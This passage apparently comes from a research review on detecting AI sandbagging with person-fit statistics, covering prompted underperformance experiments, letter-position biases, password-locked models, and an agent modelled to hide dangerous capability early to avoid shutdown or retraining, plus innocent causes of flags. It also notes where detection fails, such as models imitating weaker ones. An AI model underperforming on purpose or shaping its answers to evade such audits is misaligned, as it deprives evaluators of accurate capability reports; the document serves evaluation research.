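The incentive framing is the exception, with 7 of 10 uniform runs flagged. The difference from the other two framings is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01 by Fisher's exact test), although the comparison was chosen after the results were known. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps models followed the incentive prompt on some requests and not on others, which would leave scattered failures among the easy items. If so, person fit detected incomplete compliance and would have missed a model that followed the same prompt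 more consistently.

The researchers also repeated the plain framing with 100 of the 196 items, chosen at random. They flagged all 11 targeted runs, one more than before, and 1 of 11 uniform runs, one fewer. Halving the number of items should shrink the expected lz by about 30%, so most targeted runs must have been well past the cutoff with the full set. The repeat is weak evidence about milder sandbagging, which might be detectable with 196 items but not with 100.

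### Comparing a model with its own past

To detect uniform changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a test that compares a model's ability with an earlier estimate for the same model. The auditor gives the model 40 items, estimates its ability and flags the run if the shift is larger than the smallest gap that a 40-item test can resolve at that ability. The researchers worked out that gap from how hard it is to tell pairs of models in the cohort apart with such a test.

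Uniform prompts raised ability by a median of 1.69 logits and by as much as 3.94. On the ten-item test, an increase of 1.69 logits from an ability of 0 would raise the average number of passes from 5 to 7.7. The ability-shift test flagged 26 of the 31 uniform runs (84%, exact interval 66% to 95%), including all 17 of the plain and persona runs that lz had missed.

Counting a flag from either test as a detection caught 94% to 97% of runs in every scope. In the uniform scope, only one or two of the 31 runs went undetected, and they must have been incentive runs. In the triggered scope, the second test added nothing because lz alone had flagged 29 of 30 runs. The tests complement each other because a selective change disturbs the answer pattern but barely moves the estimated ability, while a uniform change does the reverse.

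The combined figure has no reported false-positive rate. An auditor who accepts a flag from either test will flag at least as many honest models as with lz alone, so the rate is 10% or more. It could be much higher in practice, because a new version, a different host or a revised safety policy could change a model's ability without any intent to mislead. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one hosted model again after two months, its scored answers differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling. They interpreted this as a change in the service behind the model's name.

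The test also requires a stored estimate that reflects the model's real ability. If a model has been overcautious under evaluation since its first release, the stored estimate already includes that caution, and the new estimate will match the stored one. An auditor who sees a model for the first time has no stored estimate and can only use person fit.

### Whether the suspects helped to calibrate the test

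Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not name the suspect models or say whether they included those models' honest answers when estimating the item parameters. They probably did, because they measure each ability shift from a "genuine baseline", and the obvious source of such baselines is the cohort of models they had already tested. They also describe no separate calibration for the audit, although they held out a quarter of the models when they tested shortened benchmarks.

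The overlap should have little effect on the detection rates, because one model among 171 can change an item's pass rate by at most about 0.6 percentage points. To the extent that the item parameters reflect unusual patterns in a suspect model's honest answers, the answers that stay the same when it sandbags will fit slightly better, which makes the sandbagging run harder to flag.

The overlap matters more for the false-positive rate, which may exceed 10% for models outside the cohort. Nobody has measured the rate for such models. A repeat of the experiment could exclude each suspect and its relatives from the calibration, then run the audit on a similar number of new honest models under ordinary system prompts. With 30 such models, a true false-positive rate of 10% would produce about three flags and a rate of 30% about nine, so even a small trial would reveal a badly wrong cutoff.

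### What caution implies about capability tests

In their summary, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the main worry as a scheming model that performs poorly on purpose. Every instruction they gave pushed models towards passing more items, so the experiment did not test deliberate underperformance. The results are good evidence that lz can detect a model that makes itself look safer on part of a benchmark, but they do not show whether lz would detect a model that hides its knowledge of chemistry.

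Hidden capability may be easier or harder to detect than increased refusal. In simulations by Armstrong and colleagues, extra failures were easier to detect than extra passes for examinees of average ability, which favours the detection of hidden capability. On the other hand, chat models are trained to refuse, so refusing more is a familiar behaviour, whereas a model told to fail a physics exam has to work out how. It may fail at random, fail only the questions that look hard, or not manage to fail at all, and each of these produces a different answer pattern.

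All the suspect models were also following an instruction in their prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be easier to catch than models trained to sandbag, or schemers that vary their answers to avoid detection.

### The patterns that models leave when told to fail

Cacioli ran two experiments on how small models underperform on a capability benchmark. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrowed the below-chance criterion from tests that detect faking in humans. It used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question has ten options, so random guessing scores about 10%. Cacioli used a system prompt to instruct three models to underperform deliberately and answer as if they were much weaker. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, all tiny by current standards.

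None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B on law. The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as in the honest condition on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Classifying such a model as honest is hardly an error, because it did not underperform much.

When Llama-3-8B was instructed to do badly, its accuracy fell from 58% to 42% in psychology and from 49% to 30% in economics. It underperformed mostly by favouring certain letters, choosing option E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%, regardless of where the correct answer was. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

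When Cacioli instead gave the more specific instruction to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy dropped to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0% in both psychology and economics. Both models could therefore find and avoid correct answers, but did not do so when told to "deliberately underperform". Llama-3-8B stayed above 10% even with this instruction. The pattern left by sandbagging thus depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model, so a detection rate for one prompt is a weak guide to the rate for another.

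The preference for E and F might have come from the way MMLU-Pro orders its options. Cacioli (2026) checked this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by rotating the ten options of every question and repeating the test. Llama-3-8B chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% after rotation, even though the content at E was now different. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer landed on E and 4.3% when it landed on A, compared with 38.0% when the model answered honestly.

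This is convincing evidence of a position bias in one model, but the details are less certain. Cacioli had predicted that the model would keep the same letter for more than half of the individual questions after rotation, but it did so for 37.3%. The model also chose E much more often than it had on the same questions in the first experiment, and Phi's earlier preference for J did not return. Qwen and Phi again changed too little to qualify as sandbagging.

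Cacioli did not calculate a person-fit statistic for these answers, but the likely effect can be inferred. The position of the correct option has no obvious connection with a question's difficulty, so a model that defaults to E fails easy and hard questions alike and passes some of each by luck. In psychology, Llama-3-8B got 35% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. This resembles the model in the previous section that discards 30% of its correct answers at random, which lz detects about 95% of the time with 100 well-spread items. The power would probably be lower in physics and law, where the honest Llama-3-8B got only about 27% right and so had few correct answers to lose.

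Counting the chosen letters would detect this model with less effort. Cacioli measures the spread of the answers with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. For Llama-3-8B, the entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681. The response matrix used for person fit omits this evidence because it records only passes and failures. But letter counts work only on multiple-choice tests, and Cacioli warns that other high-pressure prompts may also cause a position bias in honest models. More capable models might avoid answers based on their content, leaving no bias towards any letter.

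The same paper mentions that van der Weij and colleagues proposed another signal, the capability profile, which is in effect the person response function. Like person fit, it misses a model that reproduces a weaker model's profile. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), black-box methods, which study only a model's inputs and outputs, failed to detect sandbagging models trained to imitate weaker ones.

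Sandbagging could also show up in the order of the answers. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, modelled an agent that takes 50 tests of dangerous capability in a row. The evaluators shut down or retrain the agent if its running total exceeds a threshold; otherwise, it is free to act as it likes afterwards. With a lenient threshold, the best strategy was to take the most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests and then mix in safer ones. The agent had to hold back sooner when the threshold was strict.

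The value of lz does not depend on the order of the answers, so it cannot directly detect that a model stopped trying partway through a test. Dyer and colleagues propose a separate test that uses the sequence of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, and they tried it on simulated agents. Order should matter little on most benchmarks, because each question starts a new conversation and the model cannot keep track of its earlier results. It could matter in a long agentic evaluation, where the model remembers them.

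### Experiments that are still missing

No published experiment appears to have applied a person-fit statistic to models trained to sandbag on a capability benchmark. Developers usually build such models by password-locking, which means training a model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. An experimenter can use the password to measure the model's real ability and see which answers change when it is locked. An audit would run the locked model on a calibrated benchmark without the password, calculate lz, and compare the result with lz for models that had similar training but no lock. This comparison is essential because any training might disturb a response pattern.

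Experiments should also vary the training target. A model trained to give random wrong answers ought to be easy to flag on a long benchmark, and one trained on a real weaker model's answers ought to be nearly impossible to flag. The interesting cases lie in between, such as a model that learns to fail questions on one hazardous subject, or one that has to judge difficulty for itself. Nobody knows whether the errors these models make in imitating lower ability are large enough for lz to detect.

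Cacioli has released the code and data for both experiments, and other researchers have item-level answers to MMLU-Pro from more than a hundred models. Anyone with both datasets could calibrate the shared questions and calculate lz for Llama-3-8B's honest and sandbagging runs without querying any models. This would test only one compliant model, but it would at least measure failure on capability questions.

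Future experiments need larger samples as much as new designs. Estimating a 90% detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 independent sandbagging models, and the HarmBench experiment probably had about 11. Experimenters could also vary the amount of underperformance, by having models fail 5%, 10% or 30% of the questions they can answer. Every selective prompt in the HarmBench experiment called for maximum caution wherever it applied, so the results do not show how small a change lz can detect.

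## Why honest models are flagged

A cutoff at the 10th percentile of ordinary models flags about one honest model in ten. Some of them are flagged by chance. Others misfit for a lasting reason, such as a gap in their training or a grader that rejects the way they write their answers. An auditor can usually check for these lasting causes directly.

### Person fit on a medical benchmark

Luo and colleagues' MEDIRT study also measured person fit for its 71 models, which nobody had told to underperform. Screening cut the 1,100 multiple-choice questions to 645, leaving between 31 (communication) and 69 (biostatistics) in each of the 11 topics. The team calculated Zh, the uncorrected lz, for every model on each topic and counted a model as misfitting on a topic if its Zh was below −1.96.

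The 71 models and 11 topics give 781 values of Zh. If these followed a standard normal distribution, about 20 would fall below −1.96 by chance, and an honest model would have a 24% chance of at least one flag if its results were independent across topics. Luo and colleagues plot the flagged cases but do not report how many there are. The plots show flags across the whole range of accuracy and ability. Among cases with an ability below −1, Zh varies much more and has a longer tail of low values.

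In a related check, Luo and colleagues sorted the questions into five tiers of difficulty and looked for models that did at least as well on one tier as on the next easier one. They list 35 of the 71 models as showing this pattern, which they call difficulty-insensitive responding.

Most of these inversions are probably due to chance. For 29 of the 35 models, the largest inversion is under 5 percentage points, and for five of those it rounds to zero. All 21 inversions between the two easiest tiers belong to models ranked 39th or higher, while 10 of the 14 between the two hardest tiers belong to models ranked 41st or lower. Strong models pass nearly everything in both easy tiers, and weak models mostly guess in both hard ones, so a model can score slightly higher on the harder of the two tiers by chance.

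A few inversions, in which a model does better on harder questions than on easier ones, are too large to dismiss easily. Codex Mini, an OpenAI model that ranked third overall, passed 88.5% of the extremely easy questions but 98.1% of the easy ones. Llama 3.2 3B did 19.8 points better on the extremely hard questions than on the hard ones.

The topic tests are short, averaging 59 questions. Short tests give Zh a longer tail of low values, but estimating ability from the same answers narrows its spread. For a weak model taking 59 questions spread like those of the ten-item test, the two effects roughly cancel, and about 2% of honest results would fall below −1.96. Test length therefore doesn't explain the extra misfit among weak models, though short tests do make mild misfit hard to detect, especially with only 31 questions.

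The small cohort may explain more of these flags. Luo and colleagues describe 15 models as having an average ability below −1, but their table lists only five. The lower end of each item's curve therefore rests on very few models, and errors there make weak models' answer patterns look aberrant. The study's first version, posted in September 2025, used 80 models and the unscreened questions. Its estimated difficulties had a median of −0.46 but a mean of 9.5, so some estimates were clearly far too high. In the screened set, difficulty correlates at 0.96 or more with the failure rate in every topic, which suggests that the screen removed most of the questions with extreme estimates.

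### Guessing, unreadable answers and refusals

The five weakest models are small or old, and guessing is a likely cause of their misfit. The 2PL has no guessing floor, so it gives a model with ability −1.5 only a 3% chance of passing an item with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, but a random guess among four options succeeds 25% of the time. On a 60-item test, one such lucky pass lowers Zh by about 0.9. A model that guessed on every item would have an expected Zh of about −4.6 if the item parameters came from models that never guess. The effect should be smaller in MEDIRT because its parameters come partly from guessing models.

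Luo and colleagues found that weak models with three or more correct answers to very hard questions in a topic mostly had a Zh below −1.96. They interpret this as a sign that the models are sensitive to question format. Lucky guesses explain it at least as well, and correct answers to hard questions lower a weak model's Zh by definition. An auditor can test for guessing by refitting the item response model with its guessing parameter fixed at the chance rate. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* provides weak evidence that a guessing parameter helps in general. Adding one improved the fit on 43 of 53 combinations of language and subject, but the comparison did not penalise the extra parameter.

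Format failures can push a score below chance. The weakest model in MEDIRT, a version of CodeLlama 7B fine-tuned for the programming language Solidity, answered 14.8% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score about 20%, because about a third of the questions came from MedXpertQA, which has ten options per question, and the rest have four or five. If a human patient scored that far below chance, it would suggest that they were deliberately avoiding the right answers. But the prompt here asked for only a single letter, and the scoring script returned an error if it found no recognisable answer or several conflicting ones. A small coding model that often broke this format would score below chance even if it wasn't avoiding the right answers.

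The same model passed 9.6% of the easy questions and 13.7% of the medium ones, as one would expect if most of its failures had nothing to do with difficulty. An auditor can check this explanation by counting the unreadable answers, treating them as missing and recalculating Zh.

Refusals cause a similar problem on capability benchmarks that score them as errors. A model that openly declines ten questions on hazardous chemistry has the same scored response pattern as one that deliberately answers all ten wrongly. An auditor can tell the two apart by reading the answers. If the auditor treats the refusals as missing data and the misfit disappears, the refusals caused it. This leaves the model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry unmeasured, so a separate test is needed.

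### Faulty graders and wrong answer keys

Automatic graders can mark a strong model's correct answers as wrong. In a post about the work of Truong and colleagues, the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the second-highest after the researchers corrected the benchmark's flawed questions.

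Human reviewers found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100, and about 28 of these had grading faults. The post does not report a person-fit statistic for DeepSeek-R1. However, a grader that rejects one model's number format will fail that model on easy questions that most other models pass. Deliberate failure on easy questions has the same effect on lz, so an auditor should regrade the most surprising failures by hand, or with a language model that has the question, the official answer and the response. With these materials, OpenAI's o1 identified invalid GSM8K questions with 98% precision.

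A wrong answer key affects every model, but calibration partly corrects for it. If strong models all reject the official answer, the item gets a discrimination near zero and has little influence on lz. A new model that is stronger than the whole cohort is at greater risk. If most reference models choose the same wrong answer as the key, the item is calibrated as easy, and the new model is marked wrong on it for answering correctly.

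Land and Bikel look for wrong answer keys by fitting two curves to each item. In one, very strong models always match the key, and in the other they never do. If the second curve fits better, the key may be wrong. A language model given several strong models' judgments classed as mislabelled 95% of the 200 items with the strongest evidence of a wrong key. The method flagged under 1% of the items in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K but 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench, a test for reward models (models trained to score other models' answers).

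The auditor can drop such items and recalculate the suspect's lz. The auditor has to choose the items using other models' answers, because dropping a model's own worst-fitting items would improve its fit even if it were sandbagging. A person should also read the items before they are dropped. Land and Bikel warn that strong models sometimes agree on a plausible wrong answer, which looks the same in the response matrix as an incorrect answer key.

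### Benchmarks that mix skills

Models often have uneven abilities across topics. In MEDIRT, Kimi K2 had an ability of 2.04 in communication and 0.58 in respiratory and renal medicine, while GPT-5, the best model overall, had only 1.05 in communication. These contrasts are uncertain because the communication scores are based on only 31 questions. In the study's first version, which used all 100 communication questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked first in that topic.

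Uneven ability alone causes fairly mild misfit if the topics are equally difficult. Suppose a model has an ability of 2.04 on half of 645 items and 0.58 on the other half, and both halves have the same spread of difficulties as the ten-item test. When the model is scored on a single scale, its expected lz* is about −1.1, and a 5% test would flag it about 28% of the time. The misfit is worse if the model's weak topic contains most of the easy items, because the model then fails more of the items that the 2PL predicts it will answer correctly.

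An auditor can refit the benchmark by topic and see whether the misfit disappears. A good fit within each topic doesn't rule out deliberate failure, because a model that fails all of chemistry on purpose also fits well within chemistry, at a low ability. The auditor still has to explain the low score, for example by testing whether the model also does badly on harmless questions that require the same knowledge. Land and Bikel found an innocent pattern of this kind in reward models, which tended to do better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on factual ones, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units of ability.

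### Items that share a passage or template

*Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) notes that questions about one passage often violate local independence. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong.

The effect on lz depends on how strongly the answers correlate. Suppose a test consists of groups of five equally difficult items, and the unexplained parts of the answers correlate at 0.2 within each group. The variance of lz rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so a nominal 5% test flags about 11% of honest models. If a group has both easy and hard items, the effects partly cancel.

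The testlet model gives each test-taker an extra term for each such group:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b + γ)))

Here γ is how much better or worse this test-taker does on this group of items than its general ability predicts. It averages zero across test-takers, and its variance measures how strongly the items in the group depend on one another. An auditor can calculate lz under this statistical model, or use the model to simulate a null distribution in which honest AI models sometimes fail whole groups. If the suspect's lz is no longer unusual, the shared material is enough to explain the flag.

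This problem appears to be small on common benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) measured Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals after accounting for ability. Q3 averaged 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 0.002 on GSM8K. After an adjustment, 1% of HellaSwag pairs and 0.2% of GSM8K pairs exceeded 0.20. The problem may well be worse on safety benchmarks with many rewordings of one request, so an auditor should calculate Q3 for the benchmark they are using.

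### Training on some of the test items

If every item has a discrimination of 1, a model of average ability that has memorised a random tenth of a 200-item benchmark has an expected lz of about −1.0. This is about the same as for the model in the previous section that refused to answer a tenth of the items.

Items with wrong answer keys can help distinguish knowledge from memorisation, because a model that knows the right answer should disagree with the key, while one that memorised the key will reproduce it. On preference items with suspected wrong keys, Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its developers had trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks.

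Land and Bikel suspect contamination but do not claim to have proved it. They could not inspect the model's training data, and tuning the model to do well on these benchmarks could have had the same effect. An auditor with the same suspicion can test it by writing new versions of the items the model unexpectedly passed. If the model fails the new versions but other models of similar ability do about as well on them as on the originals, memorisation is the likely cause.

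### Difficulties that come from other test-takers

An item can be easy for people and hard for chatbots. In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) used this difference to look for students who cheat with AI. They ran ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each on two multiple-choice tests: a 22-item chemistry test with answers from 931 high-school students, and a 20-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 examinees.

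The researchers mixed each chatbot's 20 runs with the answers of 380 people and calculated four person-fit statistics (G, G*, U3 and ZU3). The chatbots had significantly more misfit than the people in all 24 comparisons of test, chatbot and statistic. The p-values exaggerate the evidence, because 20 runs of one chatbot are more like one test-taker than 20. Some of the misfit may also have come from the figures in both tests and from scoring skipped questions as wrong. Still, these chatbots were trying to answer correctly, and the order of difficulty was different for them than for the people.

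The items were ranked by difficulty using the mixed sample, so the ranking depended on the share of chatbots in it. When chatbots made up 25% of the sample, most of the differences were no longer significant, and ZU3 did not separate any of the chatbots from people. Suppose 80% of students and no chatbots pass item A, while 65% of students and all chatbots pass item B. With 5% chatbots, the pass rates are 76% for A and 67% for B, so each chatbot makes a Guttman error by failing the easier item and passing the harder one. With 25% chatbots, the pass rates are 60% and 74%. B is now the easier item, so the same answers no longer count as an error. The human group also shrank from 380 to 60, which made it harder to reach significance, but the average difference in ChatGPT's misfit shrank too.

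A language model scored with item difficulties estimated from human answers can look too orderly rather than erratic. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, 53% of the role-playing language model's records on a scale for mobile-device skills had an infit below 0.70, a sign of overly orderly answers, compared with 37% of the human records. On the scale for computers, the figures were 43% and 38%.

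Language can also change the order of difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared translated MMLU questions with the English originals. The relative difficulty of 21% of the items differed significantly in Spanish, 26% in Chinese and 69% in Swahili. An auditor who tested models in Swahili but used the English item parameters would therefore flag many honest models. Recalibrating on reference models tested in the same language corrects this.

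### A fault in the model or in the scale

Researchers disagree about what misfit indicates about a model. Luo and colleagues treat it as a warning. They argue that models with difficulty inversions need adversarial testing before high-stakes use, whatever their overall ability, because sensitivity to surface format drives their errors. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they say that the cause in any particular model remains open. The warning is still reasonable in practice, because a hospital should want to know if a medical model fails easy questions, even when the reason is unknown.

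Other results suggest that a single difficulty scale does not suit every test-taker. Strugatski and Alexandron found that the chatbots they tested differed from one another as well as from people, and they also note that learning disabilities can cause misfit in honest students. On this view, a flag means that the model learned things in a different order from the reference models, and the remedy is a better scale.

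A model's misfit can come from the scale, the model, or both, but the two explanations predict different things. If the scale is the cause, models with similar training should misfit on the same items, and recalibrating the scale on those models should remove the flag. If the model is the cause, the misfit should persist after that recalibration. Half the models in MEDIRT show an inversion, so when a model shows only an inversion, the scale seems the better explanation to start with.

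### Following up a flag

The easiest check is to read the answers that lower lz most. Many will be refusals, formatting errors or correct answers that the grader rejected. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer is harder to explain innocently. MEDIRT asked for only a single letter, which leaves no reasoning to read. An auditor of such a benchmark would have to repeat the questions that drew surprising answers and request an explanation.

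Repeating the whole run reveals temporary causes, such as a service outage. If the model's answers vary between runs, an honest model should change its answers mainly on items whose difficulty is near its ability, while a model that discards answers at random will also fail different easy items each time. A stable pattern does not count against the model, because an incorrect answer key, a missing skill or a fixed intention to fail one topic would all persist across runs. Running the test again with a different answer format can rule out formatting problems that a plain repeat would reproduce.

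Comparing a flagged model with its close relatives helps to sort out the remaining causes. MEDIRT, for example, lists GLM 4 32B twice, under two vendor names. The entries have abilities of 0.42 and 0.41 and the same inversion of 1.0 points between the two easiest tiers. If a flagged model shares its surprising failures with its base model and siblings, it probably inherited them. If the failures are new, the auditor should check what changed in training. Shared failures don't rule out deliberate underperformance, because a developer could have trained the whole family to underperform.
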